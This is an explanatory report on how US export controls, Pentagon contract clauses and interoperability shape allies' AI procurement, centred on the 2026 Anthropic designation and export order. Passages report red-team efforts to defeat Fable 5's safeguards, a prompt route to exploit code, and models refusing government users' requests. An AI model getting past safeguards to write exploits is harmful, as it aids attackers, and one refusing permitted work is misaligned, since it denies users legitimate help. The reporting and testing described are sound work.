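# How US Defence Supply Chains Constrain Allied States' AI Choices

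## How American defence supply reaches into an ally's choice of AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search surveillance images, combine radar and other sensor readings, plan supplies, steer uncrewed aircraft and suggest targets. Few states build all of these systems themselves. Allies of the United States buy many of them from American firms, and often run them inside American aircraft or on American computers. Typical buyers are the UK, Australia and Japan, which are middle powers, meaning states with real military and economic weight that cannot match the United States or China alone.

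American export law limits who may receive a defence system and what the buyer may do with it. Contracts with the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) carry terms that apply to the ally's own companies. An ally that expects to fight beside American forces also has good reason to buy systems that work with their equipment. People disagree about how much these pressures narrow an ally's options and how much the ally simply prefers the American product.

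### The layers of a military AI system

A military AI system is a stack of products, usually from several suppliers. In a system that watches a strait for hostile ships, specialised chips do the arithmetic. A cloud, meaning banks of servers that customers rent over a network, stores the radar and camera feeds and runs the software. A model, the trained program that recognises patterns or writes text, identifies ships in the feeds. A data platform combines the feeds on one screen and controls who sees what. A weapon or command system, such as a patrol aircraft, missile battery or headquarters, then uses the result. If any one supplier withdraws, the whole system may stop.

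No country makes advanced AI chips alone. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies printing machines that have no real substitute (*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, 2026). But buyers in London, Canberra or Tokyo usually buy American-designed chips. Computing power is even more concentrated. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity* that the US and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

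Allies have a similarly narrow choice of cloud providers. The eight largest in the world are all American or Chinese, according to the House of Lords Library, so an ally that rules out Chinese hosts and wants one of the eight must buy American. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, the American government can require a US company to hand over data that it holds abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now sell "sovereign" clouds in Europe with guarantees about where the data stays, but storing data in Europe does not by itself exempt it from the Act.

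A few firms in the same two states produce the most capable models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, offer a way to avoid depending on those firms. But Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in releasing them, and a Department of War (2026) memo instructs American contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for most purposes. A British firm with Pentagon work would therefore hesitate to build on an Alibaba model.

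British dependence has drawn the most attention in data platforms. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, notes in *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* (2026) that the American company Palantir holds a £240 million agreement with the UK Ministry of Defence.

*Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) found that the United States supplied 95 per cent of Japan's imports of major arms in 2021–25, and 85 per cent of both Australia's and the UK's. These shares are measured by volume, not price, and exclude what each country builds at home, which is a good deal for the UK, the world's eighth-largest arms exporter. They also do not count AI as such, but aircraft and missiles increasingly come with software built in, and their supplier has a strong say over that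 software.

### Contracts that travel down the supply chain

A prime contractor holds the main contract for a defence system and passes parts of the work to subcontractors. The Pentagon has no contract with the subcontractors, so it requires the prime contractor to include certain terms, called flow-down clauses, in its agreements with them.

In cybersecurity, for example, the Pentagon requires its contractors to meet standards called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). *The CMMC DFARS Final Rule Goes Live*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that prime contractors must pass the requirements on to every subcontractor and supplier that will handle protected contract information on its own systems. The contract clause, reproduced on the legal blog Byte Back (2025), also covers purchases of commercial products and services, except off-the-shelf goods. Subcontractors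 must impose the clause on their own suppliers, so it can reach a company that has never dealt with an American official. Washington can also change the terms. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the programme's second phase, though the Department of War memo records that it kept the underlying security standard in force.

Suppose a firm in Bristol writes image-recognition software for an American missile maker and for the Royal Navy. The American subcontract requires it to keep project data on systems that meet the Pentagon's standard. Running two sets of systems costs too much, so the firm leaves its small British cloud host and moves everything, including the Navy's work, to an American provider that already meets the standard. The Navy's software is now hosted on an American cloud, although the Ministry of Defence was not a party to the subcontract.

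Firms accept such terms because they want access to the American market. The US has reciprocal agreements with "qualifying countries", including Australia and Japan, under which each side lowers barriers to the other's defence suppliers. The Code of Federal Regulations lists these countries in *Qualifying Country Sources as Subcontractors* (2022). A US ban on a particular AI vendor could reach allied firms by the same route. This became a real possibility in 2026, when the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

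### Export law that follows the product

Two sets of American rules matter here. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military goods, services and technical data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and technology that also have military uses, including advanced chips.

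Under the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a controlled part stays under control after a manufacturer builds it into an uncontrolled product. The holder needs written American permission, known as re-export approval, before passing it to another country. The current text of *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), also requires this permission for a new user or purpose. Exporters must state on the invoice that the restriction applies to goods "either in their original form or after being incorporated into other items".

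Suppose a Japanese company builds a coastal patrol drone with its own recognition software and an American thermal camera on the military list. If the Philippines wants to buy the drone, the company must describe the new user and purpose to the State Department and wait for approval before shipping. If the department refuses, the company can give up the sale or redesign the drone around another camera. Selling the same drone to the Australian government might need no prior approval, because the regulations exempt American components in foreign equipment going to the governments of NATO states, Australia, Japan, Israel, New Zealand and South Korea. The exemption doesn't cover the most sensitive items or large contracts, and the seller must notify the State Department within thirty days.

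The Department of State may revoke or amend an approval it has already given, without prior notice, when it judges that this serves world peace, national security or foreign policy, or is "otherwise advisable". The regulations exclude these decisions from review under the statute that people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court.

Know-how falls under the same rules as hardware. Technical data, as defined in eCFR's *Technical data*, includes the information needed to operate, repair, test or modify a military item, so an ally that wants to change how a system behaves may need American consent to see the relevant documents or share them with its own engineers. A foreign firm also needs permission to transfer goods made with such data to anyone outside the original agreement. According to Akin Gump's *DDTC Publishes New FAQs on Activities by Non-U.S. Persons*, a law firm's summary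 of State Department guidance, this duty continues after the agreement ends. Under the same guidance, however, foreign equipment made outside any such agreement needs no authorisation, even where Americans had some involvement.

Some defence sales do not need an ITAR licence. Governments can buy directly from the US government through Foreign Military Sales, a programme governed by American arms export law but not by the ITAR. A State Department official told Congress in 2023 that this route carried the "vast majority" of US–Australian defence trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026). Since 2024 an exemption tied to the AUKUS security partnership has also freed many commercial transfers among the US, the UK and Australia from licensing, but it does not cover Japan.

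The EAR work by similar logic with finer gradations. They apply to all items of American origin "wherever located", in the words of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. They also generally apply to a product made abroad if controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for products going to a few embargoed states. Some foreign products with no American parts fall under the EAR because they were made using specified American technology; most of these rules concern sales to China, Russia and other listed destinations or buyers. Whether a product under the EAR needs a licence depends on the item, the buyer and the use.

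An ally can limit American jurisdiction over its exports of certain chipmaking machines by putting those machines on its own control list. Otherwise, any amount of American content is enough for BIS to claim jurisdiction. Japan listed the machines in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. Both kept more authority over their exports, but did so by adopting a control that Washington wanted.

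The EAR also contains a rule on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Under this rule, certain advanced models trained outside the US in a data centre full of controlled chips would fall under American export law wherever they were sent. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework the rule came from, but the wording was still in the EAR in August 2026. The rule suggests how far the idea of origin can stretch, since a model trained in Britain by a British team on British data might be subject to American export law because of the chips.

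### The pull of working together

Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces to share data and operate together. An Australian frigate and an American destroyer hunting the same submarine need compatible encryption, a common message format, and software that both navies trust with each other's secrets. The US usually brings the larger force and runs many of the networks, so its formats and security approvals carry great weight.

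Suppose the Australian navy likes a locally built model for sorting sonar contacts, and the model performs well in trials. It needs an American data feed, but the Americans admit only software that their own assessors have cleared. Clearance takes two years, and a rival American product already has it, so Australia buys that one. No law barred the local model, and nobody in Washington asked Australia to drop it. An interoperability requirement like this leaves much less of a paper trail than a licence refusal, so its effect is hard to tell apart from ordinary preference.

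### Why an American rule can bind a foreign firm

A British or Japanese company that signs a subcontract containing the Pentagon's terms is contractually bound by them, even though it is not generally subject to American law. The main penalty for a breach is commercial, as the company loses the work and probably the next contract too.

American export law can apply to a foreign firm that has signed no agreement, because regulators treat their authority as attached to the technology. In practice, they have power over the firm because it needs more of that technology. The State Department can debar a violator, which makes it generally ineligible for trade governed by the ITAR. Under the EAR, complying with a foreign country's rules does not excuse a breach of the American ones.

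With networks, the US claims no authority over the foreign firm at all. It owns the network and decides who may connect.

The US government can also restrict allies' access to AI by regulating the American vendor rather than the foreign customer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that allied governments and businesses lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

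### Constraint and choice

None of this shows that allies buy American against their will, and there is a strong case that they do so because the technology works and because building an equivalent at home would cost more and deliver less. On Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, which few governments can afford to match. The best free alternative, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, lagged on at least one military-relevant skill when British and American government testers examined it in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, the strongest American models, which the testers ran with some safeguards switched off, completed an average of 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3 typically reached step 17. In AJ Bell's *UK urged to end NHS contract with US AI firm Palantir*, Palantir's UK head, Louis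 Mosley, credits the company's technology with "better military capability". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a buyer who agrees with him is making an ordinary purchasing decision.

The arms figures give this view some support. George and colleagues found that Greece took 68 per cent of its major arms imports from France, and that Poland imported slightly more from South Korea than from the US. France, the world's second-largest arms exporter, is not among the forty largest importers. Britain, Australia and Japan could presumably also have spent differently, at some cost. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats control over AI as a matter of degree that depends partly on how a country spends its money and builds its institutions. By that account, much of any ally's dependence results from its own choices.

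Some of the constraint comes from weak contracts. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, notes that the Ministry of Defence's own AI directive tells officials to assess foreign export controls so that Britain stays free to maintain, modify and operate what it buys. But the ministry's standard contract terms predate AI and do not cover training data or model weights. The brief recommends that suppliers deposit both with a neutral third party, give minimum notice before withdrawing a service, and disclose which foreign models and computers their products rely on. Britain can ask for all of this without US permission, but a clause in a British contract cannot override an American export order.

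The argument from free choice weakens over time, because a government may choose a supplier freely and find ten years later that leaving costs too much, which is known as lock-in. Computer Weekly, reporting on a British parliamentary inquiry in 2026, cites a ten-year, £472 million cloud contract at the UK tax authority for which Amazon Web Services was the only bidder. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) describes another committee report, which warned that foreign powers could cut off key technologies. A buyer who initially considered only price and performance would have ignored that risk.

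A workable test of whether an ally was constrained is whether it would have bought something else without the American rule, clause or network requirement. A purchase it would have made anyway was a choice, even if it left the ally dependent. Applying the test to a real case means asking what the ally wanted, what steered or stopped it (a law, a contract or the need for compatibility), what it could do about it, and what it would have to give up to do so.

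The company wanted to sell the Japanese drone to the Philippines, but needed approval under American export law because of the drone's American camera. It could apply and wait, or fit another camera and pay for new tests. If the other camera is nearly as good, the constraint is mostly an added expense. If only the American camera can pick out a small boat at night, the State Department decides whether the Philippines can get a drone worth buying.

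## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and what it meant for allies

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes the Claude AI models. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. Fifteen months later, it had stopped using Claude and had told its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work.

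Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the lawsuits that followed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing on months of emails between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

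### Two limits that Anthropic kept

Anthropic sold Claude to the Pentagon on looser terms than it offered the public. The terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a person approving each strike. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to Pentagon staff. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made compulsory in Pentagon AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

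Amodei's case was partly technical. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote existing law.

The Pentagon mainly argued that the law and the military chain of command, not a private company, should settle how the armed forces use a tool. Michael also gave a practical reason. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic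 did not object to it. Still, a commander has good reason to avoid a supplier whose permission he might need during combat.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic did not accept the clause by then, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel a company to supply it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that a company endangers national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

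Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth used X to announce Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. It was the first time the US had designated one of its own companies, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note to government contractors, *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The formal letters are dated 3 March. On the day the first letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that he thought the two sides were "very close".

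### The laws behind the designation

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its contracts. Hegseth based this one on two statutes, which explains much of the later confusion in court.

The first is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. In 2010 Congress worried that the globalisation of the IT industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through the equipment it bought. For example, a foreign-made network switch could contain a hidden command that lets an enemy shut it down in a crisis. The statute defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the law listed foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements" as the source of the danger.

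Before using this power, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. He may then keep the supplier out of systems used for intelligence, the command of forces, weapons and similar purposes. Where a Pentagon contract includes the matching clause, that clause requires the contractor to "mitigate supply chain risk" in what it provides.

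The law does not require a contractor to cut its ties with the excluded company. The Pentagon's regulation does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract, and Lin noted that section 3252 does not let the secretary bar a supplier from other agencies or order every defence contractor to stop dealing with it. A missile maker would have to remove Claude from the guidance software it builds for the Pentagon, but its payroll office could keep using Claude.

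The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Mayer Brown notes that Hegseth's letter under this law also applied only to Pentagon purchases. But the law covers a wider range of products, including services with "embedded or incidental" information technology, and contractors' own systems when they process certain sensitive government information.

FASCSA also has its own flow-down clause, which applies to all subcontractors. A firm bound by it must check a government website for new exclusion orders at least every three months. If an order might affect its supply chain, the firm must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it supplied the excluded product to the government or used it while performing the contract. If it did either, it has three business days to report this and ten to report how it will fix the problem. The firm can ask for a waiver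 for a particular programme.

FASCSA is the more important of the two laws for a foreign subcontractor. The FASCSA clause has no exception for firms in allied countries such as Japan or Australia.

### How wide was the ban?

Hegseth's post on X went much further than either statute. He wrote that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a British shipyard with a US Navy repair contract from using Claude in its accounts department.

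The post would also have affected organisations in allied countries that had no dealings with the Pentagon. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their clouds, and both work for the US military. If they had followed the post literally, a hospital in Leeds or a ministry in Canberra that used Claude through Amazon would have lost access.

Amodei (2026) wrote on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the designation "plainly applies only to" the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so even a defence contractor could keep using it for everything else. He had an obvious interest in reassuring customers, and he was discussing only the letter under section 3252. But Mayer Brown's lawyers agreed with him on the main point. They found that neither contract clause bars a contractor from using Anthropic's products outside its defence work, and that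 the Pentagon did not claim in its letter that the designation covered commercial contracts.

The Pentagon's internal instructions fell between the post and the letters in scope. On the same day as Amodei's statement, the Pentagon's chief information officer sent its leaders a memo telling them to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Under the memo, the prohibition applied to all contracts with defence companies, and officials were to write it into current and future ones. A contracting officer following the memo would probably not check whether a given contract involved a national security system.

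Lin later ruled that the post had set up a "secondary boycott", in which the government punishes a company by forbidding others to trade with it, and that the secretary had no authority to impose one.

### Caution beyond the legal requirement

In the first days, agencies followed the President's order, which was broader than the designation. The Treasury stopped using Claude. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to make sure nobody could see or reach it. An internal State Department message called for cancelling everything with Anthropic and to "strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used the company's models. None of these bodies falls under section 3252, which concerns the Pentagon's own systems.

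Private contractors also had reason to drop Claude where the law did not require it. Mayer Brown warned that a firm whose contract contained the section 3252 clause might breach the clause by continuing to use Claude on that contract, even if nobody had told it to stop. The lawyers advised firms to inventory every use of Anthropic's products in government work and to expect questions about contracts that the designation did not technically cover. A contractor comparing the price of another AI subscription with the risk of losing a Pentagon customer would find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere.

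It's hard to say how many customers had to leave. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a running summary of the case, records that Anthropic gave the court evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Those are the company's own estimates, made while it was seeking emergency relief, and they don't separate customers who had to leave from those who were only nervous.

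Meanwhile, parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was releasing to selected organisations for cyber defence, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Officials who used Mythos evidently did not think Anthropic's software would sabotage them. An allied official who saw both the designation and the NSA's use of Mythos would have had trouble telling what Washington believed about the company.

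### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the section 3252 designation in the federal district court in San Francisco. It filed its FASCSA challenge in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because FASCSA cases go straight there.

In the San Francisco case, Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on 26 March, and the government appealed. On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had punished it without a fair hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal this ruling too.

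On 8 April, three judges on the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's FASCSA designation while the case went on. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces part of their order. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war. On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one.

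The two outcomes are compatible because the courts applied different laws. But headlines a month apart announced that a judge had blocked the blacklist and that a court had upheld it, and some reports got details wrong. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban* (Deutscher, 2026) clearly explains the split between the statutes but dates the ban to June, three months too late. A Korean news article, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), describes the September decision as a refusal to suspend the designation, but that refusal came in April, and in September the judges decided the case itself.

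The substantive disagreement was over whether a supplier needs bad intentions to be a risk. Section 3252 mentions an adversary who may "subvert" a system, while the FASCSA definition ends with the word "manipulate". For the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" neutrally, as arranging or controlling something skilfully. On that reading, a company's actions can make it a supply-chain risk whatever its motives, and Anthropic's restrictions were enough. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained AI models shutting down during an operation.

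Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote FASCSA against "nefarious actors" who work by deception, and that the majority had treated any supplier able and willing to enforce its own contract terms as certain to be a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, agrees with her. The association's members have a stake in the outcome because they sell to the government on their own terms of service. But the concern is reasonable, because nearly every software licence restricts what the buyer may do.

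The judges also described the technology differently. The majority wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin found that the limits on Pentagon use existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or switch off the model once the Pentagon or its contractor had installed it. She traced one well-known refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and noted that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix it.

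Lin's evidence on remote control is strong, since the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access deployed systems through a back door. But it does not fully answer the majority. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, and a model can keep a trained habit of refusing even in a system its maker cannot access. The Pentagon tests each model before use, which should catch most such habits but might miss one that appears only in an unusual situation.

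On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the FASCSA designation stands, as does its clause covering subcontractors, so Lin's ruling on the other designation does little for a foreign firm in an American supply chain.

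### Seven months to remove one model

The Pentagon planned to stop using Claude by the end of August but missed that date. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his statement that everything on the Maven Smart System, the data platform that Palantir runs for the Pentagon, had moved "months ago".

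The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting, adds that several sources said the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official told the BBC that removing such tools after integration is painful. 정 puts the delay at about two months, though the end of August to the first days of October is closer to five weeks.

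Opinions differ on what the Pentagon lost. Michael, defending his own decision, told reporters that Maven users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster than both. Another official, who spoke anonymously to Vincent, reported paying for Claude at home and doing as much with it in twenty minutes as in four hours on government computers. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

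Michael conceded that the Pentagon had made one mistake unrelated to the quarrel, by relying on a single model. The new arrangement uses several vendors. This lesson applies to allies more readily than any other in the case. The Pentagon took seven months to replace one supplier, even though it set its own deadline and has more money and engineers than any allied ministry.

### From the Pentagon to an allied ministry

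The flow-down clause is the most direct way the Pentagon's order reaches firms abroad. Suppose programmers at the Bristol firm that works for both an American missile maker and the Royal Navy use Claude on both jobs. The order binds the missile maker, which must put the FASCSA clause into its contract with the Bristol firm. The Bristol firm must then check whether it used Claude on the missile work, report any use, and stop it.

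The company may keep using Claude for its Navy work if it can prove to an American customer that it keeps the two jobs separate. More likely, it would replace Claude for all its customers, as it did with its cloud host, and the Navy's software would then depend on a different AI model.

BAE Systems, Britain's biggest defence contractor, also sells directly to the Pentagon, so the clause would apply to that part of its business without an American firm in between. As a larger company, BAE could better afford to run separate tools for its British and American work.

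These effects on allied firms are predictions from the contract terms. The documented removals are American, in the Pentagon's own systems and in agencies such as the Treasury. Some British, Australian or Japanese subcontractors probably dropped Claude too, since the clause covers them and compliance costs little.

The second way the exclusion can reach allies is through the products they buy. Palantir had built Claude into Maven, and the Pentagon's order required it to remove Claude from the version American forces use. Palantir is also a major supplier to the UK Ministry of Defence. Under American procurement law, it could still keep Claude in anything it sold to Britain, because both designations cover only what the Pentagon buys.

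Palantir would have had to be willing to keep supporting the old model. Each model on a platform needs its own security tests, and engineers have to keep it working as the platform changes. Once the largest customer stops paying for that work, the company can charge the remaining customers for it or switch them to the new model. Britain could insist on keeping the old model and pay for it, but it would need to know which model it had been using.

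On 23 March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government what assurances it had received from Palantir about the designation. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, replied on 8 April in a two-sentence answer, published as the Ministry of Defence's *Palantir* (2026). He said the ministry requires all its suppliers, including Palantir, to meet British security and supply-chain standards, and "is satisfied that appropriate assurances are in place".

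Coaker did not describe the assurances or say whether Palantir had given any specifically about Anthropic. He also did not say whether any software the ministry used included Claude, or what would replace it. There may be good security reasons for keeping such details out of a public answer, or the ministry may never have asked for them. If its contracts had contained the disclosure duty that CSIS recommended, the minister would at least have had the facts.

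The British government had no visible part in a decision that may have changed its own software. This was a constraint only if the ministry would have chosen differently, and nothing in Coaker's answer suggests it preferred Claude. Any change would have mattered little if British analysts were indifferent between models, but if they had spent a year testing Claude on British intelligence reports, they would have had to start again on a schedule set by the US.

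### Australia and the AUKUS argument

The legal instruments do not support the press claim that AUKUS extended the ban directly to Australia. The AUKUS exemption concerns export licences and does not affect which AI vendors an Australian company may use. The designation applies through Pentagon contracts, so it affects an Australian company if it has signed one or works for a contractor that has.

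Japan is outside the AUKUS exemption, yet a Japanese subcontractor to an American missile maker would face the same FASCSA clause as an Australian one, so the restriction does not come through AUKUS.

AUKUS could still matter indirectly. As Australian firms do more work on American programmes, more of them will sign contracts containing the clause. An Australian system that contains Claude might also have problems if it had to share software with a Pentagon network from which officials had removed every Anthropic product. Neither effect is automatic, and neither stops the Australian government from dealing with Anthropic directly. Anthropic has announced a memorandum of understanding with that government on AI safety and research. The memorandum is far from a defence purchase, but under Hegseth's post an Australian contractor to the US military could not have joined in the work.

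The D.C. Circuit's ruling may eventually affect allies more as sellers of AI than as buyers. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could now exclude a Japanese or British company that offered it a model with limits like Anthropic's on the same grounds, even without suspecting the company of bad faith. An allied government that wants its own AI companies to build in such limits would be asking them to risk losing access to the world's largest defence market.

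According to evidence in the San Francisco case, Claude Gov ran on systems that Anthropic could not reach, so the company could not alter it or turn it off. An ally could ask for the same arrangement as a partial defence against losing a model overnight. It would keep a copy of the model on its own secure computers, under a contract that lets it do so for a fixed time. The copy would grow out of date, and the ally would need its own staff to run and test it, but the copy would have kept working through the shutdown that followed the June 2026 export order.

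## The June 2026 order cutting foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic could affect allied companies only through contracts and products. The June 2026 export order cut off allied users directly by barring Anthropic from giving any foreign national its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. No defence contract was involved. The Commerce Department applied the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to a commercial product, and one of the two models was on general sale.

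### Three days on the market

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They were the same underlying system with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected companies and agencies use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI programs that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

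In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours with Anthropic trying to defeat the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nobody found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour at once.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, used prompts to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

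The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere access to either model, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report of the letter, carried by the Nigerian outlet News Times (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Within hours the company had withdrawn both models worldwide, including from customers in the United States. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

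### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic publicly disputed the finding but did not go to court. It spent the next two weeks working with officials and Amazon on a fix.

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". The news site The State of AI cites Reuters for a count of more than 100 cleared companies and institutions. All of them were American, according to the Chatham House comment *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5, the model that ordinary allied customers had been using, remained unavailable.

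A French engineer at a cleared American bank could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the French government's cyber defence agency could not. The department had become less concerned about the nationality of people inside trusted American organisations, but it did not yet trust any organisation abroad.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, drawing on a letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

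Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. The company promised American evaluators earlier access to its most capable new models, staff to work with them, computing power for government research, and advance copies of its reports on how attackers misuse Claude. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming work. Customers in allied countries such as Japan and Britain now use a model whose refusals partly reflect a negotiation between Anthropic and the Commerce Department.

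Lifting the order did not restore every ally's previous access. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable, it was still "coordinating" with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its international Glasswing partners.

### The power behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. BIS, the department's export control bureau, normally publishes changes to its rules, but with this kind of letter it privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement binds that company at once.

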